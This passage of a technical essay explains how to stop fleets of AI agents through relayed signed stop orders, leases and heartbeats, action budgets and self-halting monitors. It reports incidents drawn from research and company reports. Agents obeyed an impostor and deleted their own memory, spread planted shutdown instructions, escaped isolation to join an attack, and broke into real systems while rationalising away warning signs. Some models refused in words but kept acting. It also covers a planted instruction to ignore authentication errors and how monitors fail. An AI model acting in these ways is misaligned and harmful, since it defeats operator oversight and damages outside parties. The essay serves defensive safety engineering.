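- *Rumor mongering.* The server picks another at random and passes the change on, and the recipient starts doing the same. A server that keeps calling others that already know eventually gives up.
- *Anti-entropy.* Every server regularly picks another at random, and the two compare their whole directories and keep the newer version of each entry. It is slow and uses a lot of traffic, but every change gets everywhere in the end.

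A central stop order is a form of direct mail and has the same two weaknesses. Rumor mongering avoids both, but a rumor can die out before every server has heard it. In simulations with 1,000 servers, 18 per cent never heard the rumor if each server stopped spreading it after one call to a server that had already heard it. If each stopped after five such calls, only 0.12 per cent missed it, and the traffic was 6.7 messages per server. The share that misses the rumor is roughly *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of messages per server.

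In a directory, a few missed updates are a nuisance that anti-entropy fixes later. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, the same percentages would leave either 180 agents or about one still running. So a fleet should use both methods, with anti-entropy comparisons running far more often than Xerox's, which ran at night.

If a server simply erased an entry, its neighbours would copy the old entry back. Xerox therefore used a "death certificate", a dated record of the deletion that spread like any other update and cancelled the old copies it reached. Servers could discard certificates after a fixed time, such as thirty days, while a few kept dormant copies for longer.

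A sub-agent that was offline when a stop order went out may come back and carry on with its task, so its peers have to store the order and pass it on when it returns. The order also needs a version number like the one in Zhu and Wang's ledger. Otherwise, a leftover order against version 7 could halt the fleet after finance has restarted it under version 8.

### Seven rounds or ten

Suppose one unit in a fleet of 10,000 receives a stop order, and in every round each informed unit tells three others that haven't heard. The number of informed units then quadruples each round:

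4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 and 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384,

so seven rounds are enough.

That assumes every message reaches a unit that hasn't yet heard the order, which requires a plan for who tells whom. A fleet already has a rough plan, since each agent can know which helpers it started. But if one of the three units due to get the order in the first round has failed, about a quarter of the fleet never gets it.

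Choosing peers at random needs no plan, but some messages go to units that already know. Mercier, Hayez and Matos (2017), in *Optimal epidemic dissemination*, give the standard formula for the number of rounds when each informed unit tells *f* random peers in a fleet of *n*:

rounds ≈ log<sub>*f*+1</sub> *n* + (ln *n*) ÷ *f* + a constant.

With *n* = 10,000 and *f* = 3, the two terms are 6.6 and 3.1, so the answer is about ten rounds. Working out the average round by round shows where the extra ones go:

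| After round | Units informed, every message finding a new unit | Units informed, peers chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 252 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 3,230 |
| 7 | 10,000 | about 7,430 |
| 8 | | about 9,720 |
| 9 | | about 9,985 |
| 10 | | all but one, or all |

Choosing recipients at random wastes almost no messages at first, because nearly every unit is still uninformed. By round seven, most messages go to units that already have the order. Panagiotou, Pourmiri and Sauerwald (2015), in *Faster rumor spreading with multiple calls*, prove that even when some units make more calls than others, the number of informed units multiplies steadily at first, and the last few are then reached slowly. Near the end, all of a round's messages miss a particular unit with probability *e*<sup>−3</sup>, so each round leaves about a twentieth of the remaining units running.

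Units that haven't heard the order can speed this up by asking. If the roughly 280 units still uninformed after round eight each asked three random peers whether there was a stop order, all of them would almost certainly find out in that round. The drawback, as Mercier and colleagues note, is that units have to keep asking when there is no news, and there will hardly ever be a stop order.

At this size, relaying the order isn't really faster than having a central program message every unit itself. If a round takes a tenth of a second and each unit acts once every two seconds, as the retailer's do, the fleet would take about 3,400 more actions while the gossip spread. A centre that sent 10,000 messages a second would hold that to about 2,500. With a million units, the centre would need 100 seconds and gossip only about fifteen rounds, or a second and a half, although a centre could use more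 than one sender. For most fleets, the main reason to relay the order is to reach units that the centre can't reach or has no record of. On a train, relaying also made the signal much faster, but that advantage mostly doesn't carry over to agents.

### When some of the deliveries fail

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how well different delivery methods cope with a blocked path. In experiment E-B17, they modelled 1,000 gateways that each held a stored copy of an agent's permission, then withdrew the permission while blocking the operator's own path to some of them.

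The study compared ten mechanisms on the same simulated traffic. Two pushed the stop order out to the gateways, either as signed notices with retries or as a stream of security events. Five had the gateways look it up. Of these, two polled a signed log, one polled a status list, and two checked with the centre on every call, with one allowing the call if no answer came and the other refusing it. Two let permissions expire, either after a fixed one-minute period or when a heartbeat passed along by gossip stopped arriving. The last pushed the order directly and also let gateways recover a missed order from their peers or from a readable log.

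To pass, a mechanism had to stay within limits the researchers had set beforehand, including at most 8.1 messages per gateway. With 20 per cent of the gateways cut off from the operator, both pushing methods reached only the other 80 per cent. Log polling and push with repair both passed. Under log polling, each gateway admitted about 50.5 calls on the withdrawn permission before it caught up, compared with 0.877 under push with repair, which used 8.001 messages per gateway.

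With 50 per cent of gateways cut off, push with repair still admitted only 1.663 such calls per gateway, but it failed because it used 9.501 messages per gateway, over the limit. It probably needed more messages because every gateway that misses the push has to get the order some other way. The message counts at 20 and 50 per cent fit a pattern of about seven messages per gateway, plus five more for each gateway cut off. If that pattern holds, the mechanism would exceed the limit at about 22 per cent suppression, so it only narrowly passed at 20 per cent.

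It was right to let the failure stand, because a limit shouldn't move after the results come in. But the mechanism failed by exceeding its message budget, and it kept stopping calls. An extra 1.5 messages per gateway seems minor when a fleet is paying refunds to a thief. A more serious weakness is that the experiment blocked only the operator's path and left the repair routes open. If the data centre in Singapore loses every outside link, its units can pass a stop order among themselves only once one of them has it. The ten mechanisms were also simplified models, so the message counts may not match those of real products.

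### A stranger called Chris

A train's air brakes stop it if any hose breaks. The control valve works the same way whoever released the air, which is acceptable because a vandal has to be standing beside the train to release it. A fleet that halted for any correctly formatted message would halt for anyone able to send one, from anywhere in the world, and relaying would carry a forged order, or one sent by mistake, to every unit.

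Agents have already been fooled this way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents their own machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Someone else changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and started giving Ash orders. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash refused, because renaming a Discord account doesn't change its permanent ID. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. Ash complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

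Ash could tell the two accounts apart and had just done so, but the check failed because it depended on a language model remembering to make it. Asking the sender for confirmation doesn't help much either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites another case from the same study, in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then verified their owner by asking for confirmation through the Discord account that might have been compromised.

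An order from a fellow agent may be no safer than one from a stranger. Another researcher persuaded Ash to keep rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added a "Security Test Day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried to do so when reminded of the date. It also shared the document with other agents unprompted, so the bad instructions had also begun to spread from agent to agent.

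### Orders that each unit can check

The usual protection against forgery is a digital signature. Whoever has authority to stop the fleet signs each order with a private key, and every supervising program holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Each signature fits only one exact message. A unit can accept an order from any peer, however untrustworthy, because the signature shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The signed text should also name the fleet and the version of the permission, so that an intruder can't save an old order and send it again.

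Relaying a stop order takes very little computing. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) measured signed heartbeats at 168 bytes each, and a machine could check a signature in about 0.08 milliseconds. His design lets peers forward heartbeats to each other and includes a heartbeat that tells agents to shut down. If stop orders were the same size, ten rounds of gossip among 10,000 units would take about 95,000 messages, or 16 megabytes across the fleet. Checking the order at each of ten hops would add less than a millisecond in total.

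Looking after the keys is harder. Every unit needs the public key before trouble starts. A thief who steals the private key can stop the fleet, and in Deochake's design a thief with the key for ordinary heartbeats can keep revoked agents running until somebody replaces the key at every service. If only one person holds the stop key, that person may be asleep when the refunds go astray. Each extra holder makes a quick stop more likely but also makes the key easier to steal.

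*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system for agents that run jobs on supercomputers. Each machine has a hardware device that holds the signing keys. A group of coordinators can permanently remove a machine only if its own device has signed a report of tampering or an administrator approves. An accusation from another machine has no effect. The coordinators must also agree with one another, so corrupt coordinators can't forge a decision if they make up less than a third of the group.

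Supervision added about three seconds to the start of a sixteen-process job and didn't slow the computation itself. The more important drawback for stopping is a safety rule that halts every machine if fewer than two coordinators are left. An intruder who can't forge a stop order might therefore still halt every machine by knocking out coordinators, which partly brings back the problem of the broken hose.

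*On Propagating Updates in a Byzantine Environment* points out that Demers and colleagues considered only harmless failures, such as crashes, and that spreading news among servers that may lie needs a different analysis. Signatures prevent a captured unit from inventing a stop order, but they can't make it forward one. Random gossip tolerates such silence well, because a silent unit has the same effect as a few lost messages. Mercier and colleagues prove that when uninformed units ask others for news, the number of rounds needed to spread it still grows only with the logarithm of the fleet's size, even if an adversary picks a fixed share of the units to fail.

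### What else the channel can carry

A network that lets every unit pass a stop order to its peers may also let agents exchange other kinds of messages. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes assigning work this way, without a central scheduler. An agent that comes across a new task would tell a few random peers, who would tell others, until a suitable agent took it on. This would be useful in normal operation, but it would also let a fleet keep handing out work after somebody had stopped its orchestrator.

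In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to the investigations that Perez cites, the agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A relay for stop orders would have deliberately linked the machines of agents that OpenAI was trying to keep apart for safety.

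A designer can restrict the channel by giving only the supervising programs access to it and having them forward only short, fixed-format messages signed with the stop key. An agent then cannot write on the channel unless it takes over the supervisor beside it. The agents in OpenAI's test did break out of the environment meant to contain them.

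## The case for permission that lapses unless it is renewed

On the Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping detonators to the rail. These small explosive charges went off under the wheels of the next train, whose driver then had to stop and go forward cautiously, looking out for a signal. Under the company's rule book, which Perez quotes, the absence of a signal "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". The driver didn't need to know why there was no signal, for example whether the guard had hurt himself or lost his lamp.

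If agents stop whenever they receive no signal, they can be halted even when a stop order from the centre or a neighbour would fail to reach them. Perez notes that process plants commonly follow the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards a safe state. An agent fleet could do the same if its agents ran on leases, which end unless somebody renews them.

### Leases

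*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed renewable, time-limited permissions for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. Before the server changed a file, it needed approval from every workstation with a copy, so one crashed workstation could hold up the change indefinitely. If each copy came with a ten-second lease, the server had to wait at most ten seconds, by which time any workstation that had not replied would have stopped using its old copy.

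A fleet operator needs the same kind of knowledge about agents that have gone silent. A lease provides it if the payment service refuses every request made after the lease ends. The lease is then an enforced deadline of the kind Zhu and Wang accept.

Gray and Cheriton also found a way to withdraw permission without contacting any workstation. For files that nearly every workstation used, the server would regularly broadcast a renewal. To change one of these files, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for the old lease to expire.

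The holder and the grantor of a lease need clocks that run at nearly the same speed, though the clocks needn't show the same time of day. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder carries on after the lease has ended on the grantor's clock. *Bodega* (2025) describes a version in which the holder gives up the lease slightly early and the grantor waits slightly longer than the agreed term. In Metere's system for supercomputers, each machine counts its lease from when it sent its heartbeat, not from when the reply arrived, and subtracts a safety margin. The lease therefore always ends on the machine before it ends in the coordinators' records.

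Short leases stop things sooner but need more renewals. On Gray and Cheriton's file server, ten-second leases would cut the traffic spent on checking copies to a tenth of what checking at every use required. Total traffic was then only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never ended, so a longer term had little more to offer. (The figures come from one 1980s workstation recompiling a program, so an agent fleet would need its own.)

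### A heartbeat in every request

Agents' credentials usually already expire after a set time. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs access to online services, they typically last 15 to 60 minutes. A designer could issue credentials that expire much sooner, but each agent would then have to keep fetching new ones from a central issuer, which a network fault could make unreachable.

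Deochake's design, published in May 2026, makes a long-lived credential useless without a recent heartbeat from the agent's "parent", the agent that started it. In the retailer's fleet, the orchestrator is the parent and the payment service checks the heartbeats:

1. *Setting up.* The orchestrator creates a pair of keys that it uses only for heartbeats. It gives each sub-agent a signing key and a credential that ties the sub-agent to the orchestrator's heartbeat key. The payment service stores the public half of that heartbeat key.
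2. *Sending heartbeats.* The scheme divides time into numbered intervals of ten seconds. In each interval, the orchestrator signs the current number and sends the result to its sub-agents.
3. *Making a request.* When a sub-agent wants to pay a refund, the payment service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
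4. *Checking the request.* The payment service compares the interval number in the heartbeat with the one on its own clock. If the heartbeat is more than three intervals old, the service refuses. Otherwise it checks the orchestrator's signature, the tie between the credential and this orchestrator, and the sub-agent's signature.

To stop the fleet, finance stops the orchestrator's heartbeats. The payment service can detect this using only its clock and the stored key, without contacting anyone. A sub-agent can't produce a heartbeat itself because it doesn't have the private key.

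The bound on how long a sub-agent can carry on is

**longest time after shutdown = freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error.**

With a window of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, sub-agents can continue for up to 40 seconds after the orchestrator stops, plus any clock error. The limit is longer than the window because the service counts in whole intervals, so it accepts a heartbeat from interval 100 until the end of interval 103. If the orchestrator stops just after signing that heartbeat, the sub-agents have 40 seconds left, and if it stops just before the next one is due, they have 30.

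At five refunds a second, the retailer's fleet would pay 200 refunds in forty seconds. A one-hour token can last 3,600 seconds after shutdown, ninety times as long, which would give the fleet enough time to clear the whole backlog of complaints.

A central order that gets through stops the agents in much less than forty seconds. The heartbeat matters most when head office can reach neither the forty sub-agents in Singapore nor a payment service that they can still use. If those sub-agents depend on an orchestrator at head office, its heartbeats stop arriving when the link breaks, and the sub-agents pay at most about forty refunds before they stop, compared with 3,600 an hour without heartbeats. Nobody has to notice the break or give an order. But if the orchestrator is in Singapore too, its heartbeats keep arriving and the sub-agents keep paying refunds, so the location of the heartbeat's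 source matters a good deal.

### Killing the orchestrator

Deochake tested this on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five agents worked on a software project in a sandbox, reading files, reviewing code and querying a database, until he killed their orchestrator. After that, agents with one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he measured. Agents with heartbeats made 48 in 11.9 seconds and then no more, which was within the 20-second bound given by the test's settings. Agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so the difference came from how long they could keep working.

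He also planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going. When only a guardrail (a filter on what goes into and comes out of the model) restrained the agent, it made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the model still obeyed the planted instruction, but all ten of its attempted calls failed. This is good evidence for putting the check at the service, where the agent can't override it.

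A larger test had 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, fifteen workers and thirty sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds, again under the 20-second bound. The lowest level lost access slightly sooner than the levels above it, so the delay did not grow with depth, as it would if a stop order were relayed down the levels. The number of signatures to check, however, does grow with depth.

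In two stress tests, agents kept their access longer than the formula allows. An agent at the bottom of a three-level hierarchy kept its access for 8.16 seconds against a bound of 8, and fifty agents under one parent took up to 9.04 seconds to lose theirs. Deochake counts both tests as passes, and the excess may only be the time the tests took to run, but an operator should probably allow a second or two beyond the formula.

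Heartbeats increased the time taken by five representative tasks by only 0.71 per cent, from 19.56 to 19.70 seconds. Checking each tool call took about 6.5 milliseconds, while each call to the language model took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds.

This scheme depends on accurate clocks, while others depend on the network. If the payment service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the 40-second limit becomes 70 seconds. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, so the service cuts agents off early. An ordinary uncorrected quartz clock drifts by less than two seconds a day, and computers on a network correct theirs regularly, so relying on clocks instead of the network seems better for most fleets.

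### Somebody still has to stop the parent

Deochake states that his scheme does not detect misbehaviour. A person or a monitor has to notice the trouble and shut down the orchestrator, and the forty seconds begin only after that shutdown. An orchestrator that an intruder has hijacked can keep sending valid heartbeats. An orchestrator whose language model has gone wrong can also keep sending them, because they come from a simple loop that runs alongside the model.

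A designer can make renewal depend on more than the orchestrator being switched on. In Metere's system, a machine gets a new lease only if its hardware device reports no tampering. Any change to the rules or the membership cancels every lease, and each machine must then renew under the new terms. A retailer could require finance to approve renewal every hour. But each of these conditions is another way to detect trouble, and the lease only ensures that a machine stops when a condition isn't met.

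Stopping a single sub-agent is harder than stopping them all. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But all sub-agents under one parent use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get a copy from a sibling and keep running. This would be easier if agents forwarded heartbeats to one another, which he offers as an option. It would be safer to cancel the sub-agent's own credential as well, but the cancellation would have to reach the services that accept that credential.

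The design also gives each credential one parent, while real agents often have several. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, ran agent workflows built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit, and found shared agents in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input. They then withdrew one parent's permission at a time. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link also stopped shared agents in 320 cases where another parent's permission still stood. Their rule is that an agent should stop only if every chain of permission leading to it used that link. (This assumes that any one parent's permission is enough.)

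Leases can follow this rule naturally if a shared agent holds a separate credential from each parent, because the agent keeps whichever credentials are still fresh. Leases also prevent an error that can occur when both parents withdraw at once. A program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately counts the other parent's permission as intact both times, and so leaves the agent running. With leases, both credentials expire and the agent stops.

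Even a lapsed lease doesn't cancel work that another program has already accepted, such as the queued payment in Zhu and Wang's example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats time limits as a backstop. It first calls for an orchestrator that is shutting down to signal its sub-agents to do the same. Time limits then stop sub-agents left running without an orchestrator, and caps on the number of agents and on their calls limit what any still running can do.

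### Counting actions instead of seconds

A fast agent can do a lot of damage in forty seconds. An operation budget instead allows the agent a fixed number of actions before it must ask for permission again. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this method with three others by the number of actions an agent can take after someone revokes its permission.

He simulated one agent taking 100 actions per "tick", the simulator's unit of time, and revoked its permission at the start. In the table, *v* is the agent's speed, *d* the network delay, *c* the time between checks, *T* the length of the lease and *n* the budget.

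| Method | Most actions after revocation | Setting | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate push of the revocation to the agent | *v* × *d* | 5-tick delay | 500 |
| Check-on-use, with a check at intervals | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Lease | *v* × *T* | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | *n* | 50 actions | 50 |

The results match the formulas exactly, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed with no random variation. The comparison is also slightly inconsistent, since the check-on-use result is based on a network delay of one tick and the push result on a delay of five. With five ticks in both, check-on-use would allow 2,800.

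Suppose an agent has a budget of *n* actions and has used *k* of them when its permission is revoked. It can take *n* − *k* more, and then it has to ask for a new budget and doesn't get one. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it.

A budget therefore has a lower worst case than a push whenever

*n* < *v* × *d*.

In the simulation, any budget under 500 passes that test. For the retailer, no budget passes if a pushed order arrives in one second. Each sub-agent takes one action every two seconds, so *v* × *d* is only half an action, and a budget must be at least one. A budget of 50 would keep a sub-agent going for 100 seconds, which is also longer than the forty-second lease. To stop a sub-agent sooner than the lease would, the budget would have to be under 20 actions.

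Parakhin's banking simulation fits this pattern. It had ten agents on three levels, each acting in about half the ticks. After revocation, the agents took 14.9 actions on average with a push, 29.9 with a 120-tick lease, 32.3 with a budget of 60 and 35.3 with check-on-use. Because these agents were slow, the budget no longer had its big advantage.

He recommends that agents faster than about ten actions a second shouldn't hold time-limited credentials. That seems too strong. If a budget has no end date, an agent that goes offline with 50 unused actions can come back a month later and use them. A designer can set both a budget and a time limit and let permission end when either is reached, so that an agent takes at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T* actions.

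Budgets also add up across a fleet, because the limit applies to each agent and each kind of permission separately. With 50 actions each, 200 sub-agents could take 10,000 actions, while the forty-second lease would hold them to 4,000. If sub-agents can give new helpers budgets that don't come out of their own, there is no fixed total. Parakhin also points out that a hijacked agent could spend its budget on the most harmful actions available. Fifty refunds of $10,000 use up no more of the budget than fifty of $10. A separate, much smaller budget for refunds would help, and allowing one refund per renewal would limit the retailer's fleet to 200 refunds.

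An agent with a small budget must renew it often. If each renewal takes one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 1 ÷ *n* for a budget of *n*, or 2 per cent for a budget of 50 and 10 per cent for a budget of 10. He thinks the method loses its advantage over a push when the budget is below about five. Renewal also needs a working link to the centre, so an agent that loses the link stops when its budget runs out.

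In another of his simulations, an agent suddenly sped up to 12 actions per tick, and a monitor lowered its trust score, which automatically triggered revocation. The agent took 16 more actions on average with a budget of 100 and about 2,951 with a lease, or 184 times as many.

That comparison is not a fair test of leases, because the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not expire. The 2,951 actions came from 12 actions a tick over the 246 ticks that remained, and a longer run would have produced more. A 60-tick lease would have allowed at most 720, still far more than the budget's 16. Check-on-use, with a check every ten ticks, allowed even fewer actions than the budget, only 10.8, while a push allowed 108.

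### When only the network has failed

If a missing signal means stop, a broken cable will also stop the agents. The payment service can't distinguish an orchestrator that finance has shut down from one whose heartbeats are getting lost, so it cuts off healthy sub-agents in both cases.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure of this kind in October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and checks the server every few minutes. The results go into a database called DynamoDB, which began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that leases kept timing out for the next two and a half hours. The management system marked servers as unavailable, although the fault was in the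 database, and customers who asked for new machines got an error about insufficient capacity. Machines still failed to start after the database came back.

Scattered losses are much less of a problem. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 heartbeat intervals. When the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats, the service wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests, and at 30 per cent loss it refused 1.24 per cent. An agent that is already running has to miss four heartbeats in a row, which at 10 per cent loss has a probability of

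0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per cent.

Most of the simulated refusals therefore probably came at the start of the run, when an agent that missed its first heartbeat had no earlier one to show. An established fleet should have a refusal rate below 0.15 per cent.

But this simulation treats each loss as independent, and a broken link loses every heartbeat at once. After forty seconds, every healthy agent on the far side has stopped. Deochake accepts that this is "unacceptable for mission-critical workflows" and offers three remedies:

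- *A grace period.* The service accepts heartbeats for some extra intervals after they would normally go stale.
- *Heartbeats made in advance.* The orchestrator signs heartbeats for future intervals and hands them out early, so that agents can keep working through a short break.
- *Several delivery paths.* The orchestrator sends each heartbeat by two or more routes.

The first two lengthen the delay directly, as the retailer's figures show (leaving out clock error):

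| Arrangement | Longest time after shutdown | Refunds in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second window, 10-second interval | 40 seconds | 200 |
| With three intervals of grace | 70 seconds | 350 |
| With three heartbeats made in advance | 70 seconds | 350 |
| With both | 100 seconds | 500 |
| With a second delivery path only | 40 seconds | 200 |

The orchestrator can cancel heartbeats it has already issued by changing its key, but then someone has to get the new key to every service, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

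A second path doesn't increase the maximum delay, but it lengthens the typical delay a little because more agents will hold the newest heartbeat when the orchestrator stops. It still has the smallest drawback of the three remedies, provided that the paths don't fail together. In the simulation, it reduced wrong refusals at 10 per cent loss to 0.01 per cent.

Agents can also provide the extra paths by forwarding heartbeats to each other, if they have enough neighbours. When each of 100 simulated agents forwarded to three others, about a tenth of requests failed however good the network was, because some agents had no route from the orchestrator. No requests failed when each agent forwarded to five others.

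The same compromise arises whenever a program has to interpret silence. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting whether agents are working, has a server list an agent as unreachable after two and a half intervals without a heartbeat. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay, but with heartbeats ten seconds apart, it takes 25 seconds to detect that an agent has died.

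An agent whose permission has lapsed can wait a short time for renewal without acting in the meantime. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* describes a Google service that, according to *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026), helped make leases standard practice in large systems. A Chubby client normally gets twelve-second leases. If one runs out, the client waits up to 45 more seconds to regain contact, and blocks the application's calls to Chubby during that time so that it doesn't use a permission that may have ended. If contact returns, the client carries on where it left off, without a restart.

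Metere's system does much the same for agents. The supervising program pauses an agent when its lease lapses and resumes it when a lease returns. The pause has to reach everything the agent has started, because a simulation it launched can otherwise keep running while the agent is paused. A program can also check with the supervisor before a step it can't undo, so that it can stop at a convenient point rather than halfway through writing a file.

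The lease in that system covers only irreversible actions. A program that checks for a lease before acting can keep doing reversible work without one, but the supervisor pauses any program it runs once the lease lapses. A retailer could go further and apply its leases only at the gateway. A sub-agent in Singapore that stopped receiving heartbeats could then keep reading complaints and drafting replies on its own machine, but could not send anything until the heartbeats resumed.

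## The case for letting each unit halt on what it senses

If a sub-agent is paying refunds to a thief, a lease, a central order or a relayed order will stop it only after somebody has found out. The first evidence is usually in the sub-agent's own work, and it may take hours to reach the finance department. If the sub-agent or a program beside it can recognise that evidence, the sub-agent can halt immediately, wherever it is running, without a message, a person on duty or a working network.

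A unit that halts on what it senses can also stop before it does damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a cluster of machines). It had also queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Even an instant stop order would probably have come too late, because nobody would have had a reason to give it until the jobs were gone.

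People are a poor substitute for such a check. In an experiment that the same article reports, 1,053 paid testers worked with an agent that asked permission for its commands, and at one point a plainly dangerous command appeared in the request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. (The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless.)

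A designer can put the sensor in the model itself, in the program that runs the model, or at the gateway that the agent's calls pass through. The choice affects what the sensor can observe and whether a faulty agent can interfere with it.

### The model's own judgement

The model has the most information, because it reads its instructions, the result of every action and its own reasoning. It can therefore detect a contradiction that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a complaint from one customer about another customer's order. It halts when it judges that continuing would be wrong, without a numerical threshold, and the wording of its prompt can change when it halts.

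In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which a vague but innocent request could lead to harm, for example with a bank account or a door lock. Telling the agents that they were free to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised it by 0.40, while their helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

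The models varied a lot. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72 per cent of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never quit. Every task carried a risk by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would halt an agent whose work was safe.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested for both mistakes, halting needlessly and failing to halt, with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fine to carry out. The other has a single change, such as a conflicting record, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always halts scores zero, and random guessing would average at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50. Newer models may do better, but in this test a model's general ability poorly predicted its score.

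Some of the agents also objected too late. For instance, they cancelled a flight and only then found that they couldn't rebook it. A sub-agent makes the same mistake if it pays a refund and then reports that the refund looks suspicious.

Deciding to halt doesn't necessarily end the run. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four refused in writing but kept using their tools, and at least one wrote code to remove the record. The software had treated the refusal as ordinary text and prompted the model for its next action. Each model was run only once, so the count of four means little, but the cause and the remedy are clear. The surrounding program should end the run when the model refuses.

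The command that ends the run also has to work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. In one incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine and collected passwords.

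In another of the incidents, the model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Supporters of letting each unit halt on its own sensing hope for this behavior, but when the researchers re-ran the model from earlier in the episode, it usually continued the attack.

When the sensor is the agent's own judgement, anything that corrupts the agent corrupts the sensor too. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet and clearly acknowledged them in only about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so during that run, which is a good reason to have something outside the run assess it.

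### The program that runs the model

A language model produces text, and an ordinary program turns the text into actions. This program receives each proposed action before it happens, so it can check the action against a rule, count how often that action has occurred, and end the run without input from the model.

The simplest sensors detect repetition. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes one that trips when an agent stays in the same state for five steps, and another that trips when an agent loops too often. With a strict threshold, the second sensor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failing runs. With a looser threshold, it caught 85.2 per cent of them, and 86.4 per cent of its alarms were correct.

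The result at the looser setting is less impressive than it sounds. The paper reports a "lift" of 1.02 for the full monitor on these runs. On the usual definition, this means its alarms were right only 2 per cent more often than if it had flagged every run. Most of the runs must have failed anyway, and failure here meant not finishing a job, which is different from doing harm.

Claude Code uses a second language model as its sensor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks dangerous commands that the user hasn't authorised. Claude Code first removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the model to allow a command, and the results of earlier actions, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Removing the explanations seems wise, because in the September assessment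 the agent's reasoning misled a different monitor that read it.

A blocked agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and calls a person. If nobody is there, it ends the process.

The detection rates Anthropic has published for its own monitoring vary widely between tests. The monitoring caught half of malicious behaviour in one test, according to Axios, and about 94 per cent of simulated data thefts in another.

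The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands, which helps to explain why one block doesn't stop the agent. The retailer's fleet takes 100 actions a second, so if every block halted a sub-agent, a healthy one would halt every two and a half seconds. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance that any three particular actions in a row would all trip the check is

0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000000064,

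and the fleet would have a false stop of this kind about every 43 hours. In practice, wrong blocks probably come in clusters, because an agent that retries a harmless command may get blocked again for the same reason.

An agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to edit or stop a checking program there. Claude Code's default rules therefore block the agent from changing its own permission settings. Running the check on another machine, or under an account the agent can't use, would be safer still.

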